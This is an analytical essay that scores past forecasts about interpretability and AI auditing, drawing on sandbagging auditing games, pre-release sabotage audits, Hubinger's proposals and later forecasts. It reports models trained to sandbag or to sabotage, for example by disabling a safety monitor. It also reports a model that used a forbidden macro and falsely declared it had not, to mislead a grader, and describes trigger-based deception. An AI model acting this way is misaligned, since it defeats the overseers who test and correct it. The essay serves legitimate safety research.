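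Sometimes the agent had the right clue and failed to use it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder revealed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent might have followed the clue, so these results partly measure Haiku 4.5's skill as an investigator. They still count against inspection, because the same agent did much better with well-designed prompts.

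### A game the auditors lost

In the 2025 game, the auditors examined a model that had a hidden motive. A developer usually doesn't know whether there is anything to find, so an auditor must also be able to recognize when a model is harmless. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested this at the UK AI Security Institute in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Their red team prepared five models. Two were sandbagging, meaning that they deliberately did badly on tests of ability. The other three were honest, but could have harmless quirks that might make them look suspicious.

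The auditors spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, questioning the models and running deception probes. They judged only one of the five models correctly, catching one of the two sandbagging models but wrongly flagging all three honest ones. With up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they judged two correctly, fewer than the three they would have gotten right by calling every model honest.

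Inspecting the models' internals worked better than questioning them in this game. Probes correctly pointed to sandbagging in one model across many tests, while behavioural methods produced much of the misleading evidence. But the probes also raised false alarms, and the auditors had trouble knowing when to trust them.

Taylor and colleagues had more success removing sandbagging than detecting it. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full ability of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. But a developer may not need that proof to find out what a model can do.

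With one team of auditors and so few models, the game can't provide a reliable detection rate, but it shows that a competent team with plenty of time can do worse than guessing when its opponents are trying to mislead it.

### Audits of models on their way to release

Anthropic has audited its main models for alignment before release since Claude Opus 4 in 2025. To test whether these audits work, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues ran a light version on five models (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, 2026). They had trained three of the models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or disabling a safety monitor while claiming to repair it.

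An automatic auditor ran about 2,100 test conversations with the models. A human researcher then read the results and identified all five models correctly within two hours. On its own, the auditor caught only one saboteur. It nearly always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but left out that evidence when it summarised thousands of conversations, many of which contained milder misbehaviour.

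This is a fair test of the 2019 hope under Hubinger's condition, since the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide. One saboteur wrote in its reasoning that it had a "hidden goal" of sabotaging Anthropic. The audit succeeded, but by examining the models' behaviour, without needing to look inside them.

Anthropic has also used inspection in its audits. Its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the model's abilities and safety test results, mentions that the company experimented with activation oracles and attribution graphs when assessing the model's alignment.

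Inspecting the model's activity helped explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated this activity and found that it persistently represented the user's first language as Russian, well before the reply began. This made them suspect faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had been left in the original language. They later found such examples.

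This is the published case that most resembles what Olah had in mind. Nobody had planted the fault, the model was unfinished, and the researchers found the cause by inspecting the model. However, they already knew about the fault from the model's answers, so the tool helped them explain it, not discover it.

In another case, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a calculator program rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, which could have been a sign of dishonesty. However, the translated activity referred to deception only when the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and noticed the conflict, but hadn't planned to deceive anyone. Attribution graphs supported the first part of this explanation.

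Inspection may be most useful for judging how far to trust the other tests. If a model suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Anthropic found signs of this suspicion in Opus 4.6's activity 16% of the time in a test of destructive behaviour while coding, although the model never mentioned it. The figure was 26% for problems from a popular coding benchmark and less than 1% for real conversations. These percentages are better for comparing tests than for estimating what the model believed. The signs tended to become rarer when the researchers made test prompts more realistic, as they should if the measurement is sound.

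Auditors found more worrying behavior in Claude Mythos Preview, which followed in April 2026. One training task prohibited macros, a kind of programming shortcut, but the model used one and added a line to its program declaring that it had not. The translated activity described this line as a trick to mislead the grader. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic's tools also revealed features related to concealment and strategic manipulation in earlier versions of the model.

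Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes two decisions about who could use the model. For the first time, the company set aside 24 hours for an alignment review before allowing widespread use by its own staff, and an early version passed. Later, Anthropic decided against a general release because tests of the model's abilities showed that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without help. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far by nearly every measure, but warned that its methods "could easily be inadequate" for much more advanced systems.

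### What a planted flaw can prove

Finding a planted flaw shows that an auditor's tools can work at least once. How far that result applies to real flaws depends on how similar they are to planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model, so a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that developed gradually. It may also be harder to find in some ways. Taylor and colleagues note that a model that researchers have trained to sandbag doesn't need to reason about it. Auditors therefore can't catch it by reading its reasoning, though they might catch a model that had come up with the idea by itself.

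Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested inspection tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. They built an automatic system that looks for odd behaviour in a model's responses and investigates the cause by editing the prompt. In one case, a model made a coding error, apparently because two parameters had misleading names. The system can test this explanation by renaming the parameters and running the model again to see whether the error disappears.

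The researchers then asked agents to predict whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. Some agents saw only the transcript, while others could also use a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder. None of the three tools improved the predictions, although the researchers had chosen them because they had helped in earlier games with planted flaws. The tools usually detected both the behaviour and the feature of the prompt that might have caused it, but the agents could already see these in the transcript. The tools' output almost never indicated whether the feature had caused the behaviour.

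This result also affects how to read Anthropic's system cards. In one recent card, Anthropic concluded that a model had viewed bypassing its permissions as legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues observe that this finding is reassuring only if the model would otherwise have left the permissions alone, and that readings of its activity are only suggestive evidence of that. Most case studies in the cards also don't report what someone would have concluded from the transcript alone, so readers can't tell how much the tools added. However, the behaviours in the experiment were mostly simpler than those in system cards, and complicated ones such as fooling a grader may be easier to recognise in a model's activity.

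For a release decision, the most important question is how much comfort to take from an audit that finds nothing. Let *p* be the probability, before the audit, that a model has a serious flaw, and *d* the probability that the audit would find it. Ignoring false alarms, the probability that the model is flawed after a clean audit is:

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

Suppose *p* is 10%. If an audit catches 95% of flaws, a clean result reduces the probability of a flaw to about 0.6%. With the 58% success rate of the best tool in AuditBench, the probability falls only to 4.5%. On the hardest models in that study, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, which would leave the probability at 8% after a clean audit. Games with planted flaws can't show which of these rates applies to a flaw that arose by accident, so a developer should be careful about treating a clean audit as good news.

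### The verdicts on 2019 and 2021

The 2019 hope has partly come true. Auditors have caught planted flaws in models that weren't trying to deceive the auditors' tools, and inspection has traced at least one accidental fault to its source before release. But Olah's team wanted tools that would "reliably catch any problematic behavior", and the success rates are far below that standard. Much of the success came from questioning models, which doesn't require interpretability.

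Hubinger's 2021 proposal has also partly succeeded. Automatic auditors exist, and they describe a model's flaws in ordinary language, as he wanted. Researchers built them by giving tools to general-purpose agents, which is simpler than training a specialist on thousands of altered models. The auditors can't yet replace people, since two of Treutlein's three saboteurs would have escaped detection without a human reader.

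His prediction that failure would be informative has held up well. Sheshadri and colleagues found that current auditors struggle with models that learned their behaviour from example conversations and then received the harsher training against confession. On these models, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. The researchers have released the models, so anyone can test a new inspection method on them. The proposal would deserve a verdict of "borne out" if an automatic auditor could find most of these flaws without knowing in advance that a model had one, and could also clear honest models.

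## The dispute over whether the tools would be ready in time

Anthropic's audits examine models that are finished or nearly finished. Several safety proposals from 2019 and 2020 depended on tools that could check a powerful model's reasoning while it was still in training, and those tools had to be ready before anyone built such a model.

Whether the tools are ready in time depends on when inspection becomes good enough and when the models that need it arrive. Some doubters think good enough tools are impossible. Others think researchers will build them too slowly, or that AI will improve too fast even for a field that is making good progress.

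### What relaxed adversarial training required

Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) begins with the limits of ordinary testing. Suppose a model has behaved acceptably on *m* inputs in training and will handle *n* more after release. Each time, it has the same unknown chance of doing something unacceptable, and at the outset every value of that chance seems equally likely. The probability of at least one unacceptable act after release is then:

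$$\frac{n}{m+n+1}$$

After a million tests without a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% over the next 10,000 uses but 50% over the next million. Testing alone is reassuring only if the model will be used far fewer times than it was tested.

A deceptive model is a harder problem if it can tell training from real use. Hubinger borrowed an example from Christiano about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose two prime factors nobody knew. A model could behave well until its input contained those factors. It could check them with a single multiplication, but its trainers couldn't write such an input without first factoring the number. If the training data came from the web, the model might also be able to wait for a later date.

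Christiano's solution was to relax the job of the adversary, the system that searches for inputs on which the model misbehaves. It no longer has to produce the input, only a description of it, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then estimates how dangerous the described situation is. In Hubinger's version, the overall risk is roughly that of the worst description, *α*:

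$$P(\text{unacceptable act}) \approx \max_{\alpha}\; P(\alpha)\times P(\text{unacceptable act} \mid \alpha)$$

*P*(*α*) is the chance that a matching input turns up after release. If that chance were 5% and the model were 80% likely to misbehave on such an input, the estimated risk would be 4%. Training penalises the model according to this estimate.

The overseer has to look inside the model to find the 80%, because nobody has the input needed to find it by running the model. Hubinger wanted tools that could reveal what information a model has but leaves out of its outputs, which facts its decisions depend on, how it would act in situations that nobody can create, and what goal it is pursuing.

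The overseer starts out uncertain, so it is easy to convince that a model might be dangerous but much harder to convince that a safe model is safe. Hubinger thought the approach depended most on whether developers could find a competitive model transparent enough to pass. He wrote that the approach had little chance of working without a transparency method that made this possible.

He didn't say when the tools would exist. He expected that even extracting a model's picture of the world would take major advances.

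### Eleven proposals without a timetable

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) described several ways to fit inspection into training. Five of the eleven proposals use relaxed adversarial training, and three others have "transparency tools" in their names.

Some of them build on imitative amplification, in which a person answers questions with a model's help, developers train the model to imitate their joint answers, and the cycle repeats. The person can also use the current model to help inspect the next one. The table shows how much the demands on the tools vary.

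| Proposal | When inspection happens | What the tools have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with transparency tools | After training | Find deceptive or catastrophic behaviour in the finished model |
| Imitative amplification with intermittent oversight | At intervals during training | Catch deception as soon as it appears |
| Imitative amplification with relaxed adversarial training | Throughout training | Steer the model away from deception, and keep working when developers train on their output |
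| Microscope AI | During training and afterwards | Confirm that the model only predicts, then extract what it has learned |
| STEM AI, trained only on science, engineering and mathematics | During training | Confirm that the model thinks about nothing outside those subjects |

Hubinger still thought, as he had in 2019, that inspecting a finished model could catch ordinary failures but probably not deception. Checking at intervals during training is better, but only if the overseer checks often enough, because a model that becomes deceptive between two checks can start hiding the evidence.

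Continuous checking could stop deception from starting. However, training a model to pass an inspection tool's checks may only teach it to pass them, with its real reasoning hidden elsewhere. Hubinger hoped to make the job easier by checking for a simpler property, such as myopia. A myopic model judges its answer by a fixed standard and ignores the answer's consequences, so it has no reason to behave well now to achieve a goal later.

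Hubinger's overview comes closest to discussing a deadline where he asks whether each method is competitive, meaning whether a team with a reasonable lead could use it without losing that lead. He didn't estimate whether the tools would exist by the time a team needed them. It would be unfair to mark him wrong on timing, since he set out conditions and never forecast that anyone would meet them.

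Developers have released several generations of models since 2020 without waiting for the conditions to be met. Most of the inspection they describe publicly happens after a version of the model exists. These proposals also assumed far more accuracy than auditors have achieved on planted flaws.

### Christiano's "plausible" and MIRI's "definitely not"

Christiano had raised the same obstacle with AI Impacts in August 2019. Adversarial training can't correct a model for misbehaving on an input that is easy to recognise but hard to construct. Still, he thought the method seemed "close to working", and he could imagine that filling the gaps was just a research problem.

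He suggested two ways to fill them. In the first, which resembled verification, the attacker would only have to show that the model could conceivably do something bad. The second was interpretability, which would give overseers a signal besides the model's behaviour by showing that a decision had depended on a fact it shouldn't have. He said it seemed plausible that one of these could work, and admitted he hadn't thought much about inner alignment.

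According to Christiano, researchers at MIRI answered "Definitely not", because neither idea addressed the essence of the problem. He asked how they had identified that essence when hardly any serious candidate solutions had been tried and failed. MIRI's researchers might have put their case more strongly than his second-hand summary does.

Christiano also said in the interview that the chance of solving the alignment problem "on paper" in advance was a third or more. He meant a theoretical solution so complete that it would need no additional engineering. He gave no probability that interpretability would work, and no date.

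His optimism came partly from his experience of research. He said that researchers often fail in their first few attempts at a problem and then solve it after ten years of effort. On that view, seven years without a solution is weak evidence that none exists.

MIRI's researchers also had a practical argument, which Christiano reported with less enthusiasm. Getting any complicated system to work takes many steps, and getting it to work safely takes more, so a large and chaotic organisation will probably build a working version before a safe one. This argument is about timing, and it could be right even if interpretability can solve the problem in principle.

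The forecasts of "plausible" and "definitely not" can't be tested yet. Deception probes give overseers the general kind of signal Christiano wanted, but they miss too many lies to show that he was right. Slow progress can't confirm a claim of impossibility either.

Christiano named some evidence that would change his mind, such as an AI behaving well only to win trust that it meant to betray later, despite modest efforts to prevent such deception. AI agents that hid forbidden actions in 2026 come fairly close to this, but researchers would also have to show that the agents' earlier good behaviour was a pretence.

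### Wei Dai's complaint about cost

In October 2019 Wei Dai, a longtime participant in online debates about alignment, complained of a "wave of optimism" about interpretability among safety researchers. Dai hadn't been getting good answers to sceptical questions, and thought the researchers were optimistic by default, much as some people had once assumed that AGI would turn out well.

Dai objected mainly to the plan to turn a network into readable code and have people use it to judge the model's reasoning during training, which seemed impractically expensive. Dai expected competition to push developers to release more and more capable systems while safety methods remained too slow to develop or too costly to use.

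Shah agreed that interpretability was unlikely to help if AI progress came in a sudden jump, or if someone wanted proof that an AGI was safe. If progress was gradual, he expected ordinary engineering practices to work reasonably well, and he considered looking inside the system an obvious one to try. This held only if the first failure would not be fatal, since ordinary engineering makes systems highly reliable but not perfect.

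Dai found this more convincing, because noticing that an AI is misaligned is a smaller task than aligning it. The original complaint had been about people who hoped interpretability would solve the whole problem. Shah doubted that Olah or Hubinger would justify their work on such modest grounds.

Matthew Barnett, another participant, defended imperfect tools. He argued that if an inspector's account of a network were wrong a small percentage of the time, there would be no reason to expect a catastrophe to lie in exactly those cases. Engineers design bridges with approximate physics, and nothing steers a bridge toward the conditions where the approximation fails.

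A deceptive model might do that. Dai pointed out that Barnett seemed to argue the opposite in a post a day later, and Barnett explained that writing it had clarified for him when the tools were useful. Barnett also noticed that Olah and Hubinger seemed to agree that simple uses of the tools could fail against deception. So the three were closer to agreement than the original complaint suggests, and they still disagreed mostly about how much of the danger came from deceptive models.

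Dai's forecast has been partly borne out. Nobody trains leading models by having people read a decompiled version of them, and even listing every feature of Claude 3 Sonnet was too expensive. Developers released their models anyway. But some forms of inspection, including the monitors Anthropic runs on its models, are cheap enough for everyday use.

Shah's more modest argument has also proved partly right. Inspection helps engineers notice some problems and explain others. So far they have been able to recover from the failures they missed, but nobody knows how long that will remain true.

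### Yudkowsky's forecast of too little, too late

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, predicted that Olah's work would produce too little, too late. He said this in a chat in early September 2021, and an edited transcript, *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, became public that November.

The transcript opens with an estimate by Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, that AGI was about 85% likely by 2070. In the version that MIRI hosts, Soares argues that when a technology is very far off, experts can point to specific technical hurdles. He thought AI had passed that stage and that only intangible barriers remained. This means that nobody could count on a clear warning before AGI arrived, though it doesn't mean that AGI was close.

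Yudkowsky's forecast has no date or probability, which makes it hard to refute. Every year in which the tools fall short seems to support it, and only tools that become good enough before AGI is built would refute it. How bold the forecast is also depends heavily on timelines, because predicting that interpretability will be too late for an AGI built in 2027 is much less bold than predicting the same for one built in 2065.

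Hubinger's proposals aren't faulted for lacking a date, so Yudkowsky's forecast shouldn't get extra credit for lacking one. A narrow version of the forecast has held up, because inspection was not good enough to rule out dangerous goals in any of the leading models released by December 2026. The full version is about an AGI that nobody can align, and it is still unknown whether the tools will come too late for that. The forecast is therefore rated partly borne out.

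Whether interpretability research has produced too little also depends on how reliable its tools need to be. The field has produced monitors, some successful audits and a good deal of knowledge about networks. These are useful if catching some problems helps, as Shah thought, but they may be worth very little if overseers must judge a deceptive superhuman system correctly the first time.

### Wentworth's timetable

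John Wentworth's *The Plan* (2021) is much easier to score because it includes numbers. Wentworth, an alignment researcher, gave his approach a better than even chance of working before AGI killed everyone. His median estimate was that AGI would arrive in 10 to 15 years.

Wentworth wanted to begin with abstraction, the way a few numbers can summarise a complicated system. A box of gas contains a huge number of molecules, but soon after measuring them, an observer can predict almost nothing about the gas beyond what follows from its total energy, number of molecules and volume. The same limit applies to a human, an alien or an AI, so all three have reason to use the same summary. If Wentworth could work out which summaries are natural in this sense, he expected he could look for them inside a neural network.

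Wentworth compared the result to the invention of the thermometer. Researchers would be able to measure whether a model had a concept of a tree, or of human values, instead of guessing. He expected such tools within the plan's timetable, and thought that alignment research as a whole would have a shared roadmap and set of tools in about five years, or around December 2026.

In *The Plan − 2022 Update*, he wrote that he had privately expected the whole plan to take eight years, three for the theory and five to make it work in practice. He thought progress was on schedule or slightly ahead, although the efficient algorithms he had hoped for by the middle of 2022 "basically didn't happen". He also gave a 40% chance that within one or two years the field would be working mainly on decoding the internal language of neural networks.

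In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, Wentworth made interpretability that works robustly part of the first step. He argued that researchers kept choosing neurons or directions as their units because these were easy to measure, instead of discovering which units a network uses. If he was right, hiring more people to apply the existing methods would not have been enough.

By the end of 2024 Wentworth had largely given up hope that the field would soon settle on a shared approach, and he put the chance of a good outcome below 50%. He and his colleague David Lorell had spent three or four months trying to build an image editor from their theory, with little success. They estimated that they would have to become three or four times as productive to be on track. But Wentworth also said that their theoretical results were far beyond what he would have expected in 2020.

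*The Plan − 2025 Update* describes the main theoretical result as a foothold and says the next one has yet to be found. One commenter doubted that the pace matched Wentworth's stated belief about how close they were, and thought the theory was too broad for the few examples behind it.

The five-year forecast did not come true. Wentworth had abandoned it two years before it fell due, and by then the field had not agreed on a single roadmap. The eight-year estimate runs until the end of 2029, so it cannot be tested yet, but the plan would have to progress much faster to meet it.

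### Eight levels of transparency

*A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (Hubinger 2022) later provided a better way to measure how far the tools had to go. It arranged the problems into eight levels, with the easier ones mostly supporting the harder ones, and set no target dates. Hubinger thought the work was feasible, but also that, of the conditions necessary for safety, transparency was the least likely to be met by default.

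Some levels concern a particular part of a model, such as what one attention head does, while others concern whether something exists anywhere in the model. The second kind of question is harder, and in 2021 Hubinger had wanted auditors to face it. The levels also differ in what the tools have to withstand, from ordinary training to a model that is trying to evade them.

The right-hand column applies Hubinger's definitions to the results published by December 2026.

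| Level | What researchers can do when they reach it | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Understand most of the important parts of a finished model | Partly reached |
| 2 | Understand how those parts developed in training | Isolated successes |
| 3 | Train a model to pass a test of some part, and trust that it really has the property | Not reached |
| 4 | Find out whether a property exists anywhere in a non-deceptive model | Not reached, though audits find some planted flaws |
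| 5 | Explain how such properties developed | Not reached |
| 6 | Train a non-deceptive model to have or lack such properties | Not reached |
| 7 | Detect deceptive alignment as it develops | Not reached |
| 8 | Train deception away and know that it has gone | Not reached |

Researchers have explained some circuits in large models, but level 1 requires an account of most of the main parts. Hubinger had written that scale was the only obstacle, and that adding researchers could be enough for a few important models. That was too optimistic, because work on sparse autoencoders later ran into problems that more researchers would not solve.

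For level 2, Hubinger's best example was the sudden appearance of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. After "A B" and a later "A", they predict "B". Researchers have since traced other developments, such as Claude Opus 4.6 answering in Russian because of faulty training examples. Each of these is one of an enormous number of events in a training run.

Progress on level 3 was "essentially nonexistent" in 2022. The AuditBench results are discouraging here because internal tools became less useful even when training penalised only what the models wrote. Training directly against those tools would be a tougher test.

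Level 4 is roughly what an auditor needs to clear a model for release, and auditors are still far from it. As Hubinger himself pointed out, tools that work only on non-deceptive models can't establish that a model is non-deceptive. Even with a perfect record, a developer who has reached level 4 therefore wouldn't know whether it is enough.

He proposed to get around this by using level 6 to keep models from acquiring an ability that deception requires, such as planning far ahead. He regarded level 6 as the tipping point at which solving alignment would be within reach. The approach fails if models can become deceptive without that ability.

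He expected levels 7 and 8 to be harder still. People could probably learn to think in ways that fool any lie detector neuroscientists can build, and a clever model might do the same without knowing exactly how the tools work. For instance, it could decide to act aligned until something very strange happened and only then reconsider. The sandbagging game that the auditors lost somewhat supports this worry.

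The hopeful writers were therefore right that researchers could reach the lower levels, but the proposals of 2019 and 2020 depended on levels 3 to 7, where there has been little progress. By this measure, the doubters have been more accurate about timing, though limited progress so far is not evidence that researchers will never reach those levels.

### Amodei's goal for 2027

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later gave the field an explicit deadline. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he argued that nobody can stop the progress of AI, but people can influence the order in which things are built. Gülen (2025), in *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*, reports the goal that followed, which was for Anthropic to be able to reliably detect most problems in AI models by 2027.

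According to Dataconomy's *Anthropic wil AI tegen 2027 decoderen* (2025), Amodei also wrote in the essay that he wanted something like a brain scan for the most advanced models, able to reveal tendencies to lie or seek power. He thought this might take five to ten years, but believed that AGI could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027.

The 2027 target was a goal rather than a prediction, and it can't yet be judged because "by 2027" could mean the start or the end of the year. The signs were poor in December 2026, when Anthropic's interpretability team did not yet trust its own monitors as a main line of defence.

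"Most problems" will be hard to check even then, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws a real model picked up by accident. Anthropic could improve the goal by naming test models and a success rate in advance.

Amodei wrote in 2025 that he was very concerned about deploying powerful systems without better interpretability. Anthropic kept releasing them, as did its competitors. Six years earlier, Dai had described this pressure to deploy, which affected even a company whose chief executive took the problem seriously.

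### Slow tools and fast AI

Wentworth and Amodei both estimated how long the tools would take and when powerful AI would arrive, so their forecasts can help distinguish between two reasons the tools might not be ready in time, slow research and fast AI progress. The table gives their estimates as calendar years.

| Forecast | Tools ready | AGI | What comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wentworth, December 2021 | End of 2029 | 2031 to 2036 | Tools, by 2 to 7 years |
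| Amodei, April 2025 | 2030 to 2035 | 2026 or 2027 | AGI, by 3 to 9 years |

Wentworth's dates put the tools before AGI, but Amodei's put them after. Amodei's date for the tools is up to about five years later than Wentworth's, and his date for AGI is four to ten years earlier. On these figures, the reversal comes more from AGI being expected sooner than from the tools being expected later.

This comparison is rough because the two men were describing different tools, and Wentworth's eight years covered his entire alignment plan. But his own views shifted in the same direction. At the end of 2024 he thought AI might start improving itself without human help in two or three years, or else in about ten. On the shorter estimate, his plan would have been late even if every part had stayed on schedule.

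The doubters of 2019 could thus be right that the tools would not be ready in time, but for a reason that reflects fairly well on the researchers. If a field needs ten years and gets seven, it misses the deadline partly through bad luck and partly because it was slow. Neither timetable supports the claim that the tools were impossible to build.

The two dates also affect each other. More capable AI shortens the time available, but it can also help with the research. Language models already label features, describe a model's activity and carry out audits. Wentworth expected to hand some of his work to AI if time ran short. He doubted that this would remove the main bottleneck, because people would still have to understand the subject well enough to tell real progress from convincing nonsense.

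## Which obstacles could have been foreseen

Wentworth and Amodei could not have known exactly how fast AI would improve. Other obstacles were easier to foresee, and published work had described some of them years before the forecasts.

To judge the forecasters fairly, it helps to know who had described each obstacle and when. The forecasters may have described it themselves, or others may have done so at the time. It may have followed from published work that nobody in the debate discussed, or it may have been something nobody could reasonably have known about.

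### Mixed neurons before 2020

Olah and colleagues already knew in March 2020 that some neurons respond to several unrelated things, and they called these neurons "a major challenge". Evidence of such neurons had been accumulating for more than six years by then.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues collected the images that most strongly activated a single neuron, as other researchers had done. They then did the same for random directions, which are weighted mixtures of all the neurons in a layer. In a network that read handwritten digits, the images for a random direction had about as much in common as the images for a single neuron. For example, one random direction picked out digits with a loop at the lower left. AlexNet gave a similar result. The researchers suggested that the meaning lay in a layer's activity as a whole rather than in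 individual neurons.

*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) described mixed neurons more directly, reporting that neurons in two late layers of an image network tended to respond to a variety of concepts. For one of these neurons, the search for the image that would activate it most kept producing a mixture of a yellow dog and a bathtub, whatever image the search started from.

Other evidence suggested that single neurons were more meaningful than other directions. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) tested how well AlexNet's neurons matched labelled concepts, compared with random directions, which are mixtures of neurons. The random directions matched the concepts much less well.

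These results are compatible, because a neuron can be clearer than a random direction and still be less clear than the best one. But in 2019 a reader of this literature could reasonably have expected mixed neurons to be anything from a nuisance to the central problem.

### The remedy was also in print

The later remedy, dictionary learning, also existed before 2020. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, applied it to word vectors, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words. A word such as "tie" has one vector but several senses. They argued that its vector is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors its senses would have had as separate words:

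$$v_{\text{tie}} \approx \alpha_1 v_{\text{tie1}} + \alpha_2 v_{\text{tie2}} + \alpha_3 v_{\text{tie3}} + \dots$$

"Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy" (2016) showed that the vector for a word with several senses is approximately a weighted sum of one vector per sense. Each weight *α* depends on how often writers use that sense. The paper called this arrangement "linear superposition", four years before the circuits essay used the word "superposition" for image networks.

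They tested the claim by merging pairs of unrelated words into invented words with two known meanings and training new vectors for them. With ten merged pairs, the new vectors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the predicted sums, where 1 is a perfect match in direction. The similarity was still above 0.7 when they merged 30,000 pairs, about 90% of the vocabulary.

They then recovered the senses with sparse coding, which builds each vector from a few entries in a shared dictionary. Their dictionary had about 2,000 entries for vectors of 300 numbers, and each word could use at most five entries. For "tie", the method found entries for clothing, league seasons, goalless matches and electrical wiring, as well as a mistaken one for opera singers.

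Word vectors are much simpler than the activity of a language model, where the same word gets different numbers in different sentences. In March 2021, Yun, Chen and colleagues went beyond word vectors in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, training a dictionary on the activity of BERT, a language model from Google. One entry separated "left" as a verb, as in "he left the room", from its other uses. A simple classifier using only this entry's activity identified the verb about as accurately as a version of BERT trained specifically for this task.

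They even argued, as Anthropic's researchers later did, that a dictionary can reveal structure nobody had thought to look for. One entry in the dictionary for BERT responded to unit conversions, such as "56 inches (140 cm)".

The remedy was therefore foreseeable by early 2021, and a well-read researcher could have suggested it earlier. The circuits essay instead pointed to research on disentangling, which tries to learn representations that keep different factors apart. The essay also thanks Bruno Olshausen, a neuroscientist known for work on sparse coding who later co-wrote the BERT paper, so the two groups had some contact. It was much harder to foresee how well the method would work on a model thousands of times larger.

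### Explanations that look convincing

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) argued that the field relied too much on intuition and attractive pictures. It called on researchers to state hypotheses that an experiment could disprove.

Their first case study was saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. Earlier tests had found that many of these methods produced nearly the same map after researchers replaced the network's trained weights with random ones. The maps also looked much like the output of a program that only finds edges. People found the maps convincing because edges look important to them, whatever the network is doing.

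Leavitt and Morcos used single neurons as their second case study, citing Olah's work. A neuron can have a clear meaning without mattering much to the network. One language network had a well-known neuron that tracked whether a review was positive or negative, but removing it barely affected the network's ability to judge reviews. They had also trained image networks to have fewer neurons that favoured particular categories, and the networks worked about as well as before, sometimes better.

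Their criticism was too harsh on the work on curve detectors, which Olah's team had tested in seven ways, including by rebuilding them, but it was fairer for the many neurons the team had labelled after a few minutes' study. The team had also acknowledged part of the problem, writing that interpretability had no shared way to evaluate results and quoting the machine learning researcher Ian Goodfellow's doubt that the field even had the right definitions. They hoped that studying small circuits would solve this, because anyone can test an explanation of a circuit by editing its weights.

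That hope has held up fairly well. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) applies Leavitt and Morcos's standard to newer methods and finds that research on causes and mechanisms does better than the older work, but most hypotheses in that research are only weakly to moderately falsifiable. A strongly falsifiable hypothesis would need a stable unit to study, predictable effects from changing that unit, and a clear criterion for failure.

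In April 2021, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues gave the most specific warning about language models in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They collected the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. In a set of Quora questions, these were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they were about historical events and often started with a date. In novels, they were mostly about people taking things out of bags and pockets. A researcher who looked at only one of these datasets would have reached a confident conclusion about the neuron, but a different one for each dataset.

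The researchers then tested more neurons, with annotators who didn't know whether they were looking at a neuron's top sentences or random ones. The annotators agreed there was a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons but only 14% of the sets of random sentences. Across the four datasets, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average. Sets from random directions had patterns about as often as sets from neurons, at 82%.

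Part of the explanation is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activity, which places them close together. The sentences farthest out in almost any direction therefore tend to be neighbours with something in common, even if the direction means nothing. This also suggests a second reading of the 2013 result. The images for random directions may have looked meaningful because top examples are a weak test of whether a direction means anything.

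Bolukbasi and colleagues still found some directions that kept their meaning across all four datasets. They recommended testing on several datasets, which would have taken very little effort. The same advice applied to dictionaries, since Yun's team had interpreted most entries by reading the examples that activated them most strongly.

### From photographs to text

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, more than eight months before Hubinger wrote up Olah's views and thirteen months before the circuits essay. GPT-3 followed in May 2020, eleven weeks after the essay. Olah's team also worked at OpenAI and published its articles on curve detectors in June 2020 and January 2021, after GPT-3.

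Starting with vision made sense as research because images are easy to generate and check. But the essay said its claims probably held for neural networks in general, while its evidence came from image classifiers. By mid-2020, forecasters had good reason to think the systems that mattered might be language models.

In January 2021, *Transparency and AGI safety* listed language models among the kinds of network that still needed testing. It pointed out that researchers would have nothing like OpenAI Microscope to help them choose which neurons to study. Microscope is a website of images and examples for each neuron in several vision models. The paper also noted that the same design might behave differently at different sizes, and cited GPT-3 as weak evidence of this.

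### Features that change from run to run

The best candidate for an unforeseen technical problem is that the features a sparse autoencoder finds depend on the random seed used to train it. If they were the features the model really uses, training from two different seeds should give the same ones.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. They matched the features of one autoencoder to those of the other to maximize overall similarity, and counted a matched pair as shared if both its encoder and decoder directions were close enough. In Llama 3 8B, only 30% of about 131,000 features were shared.

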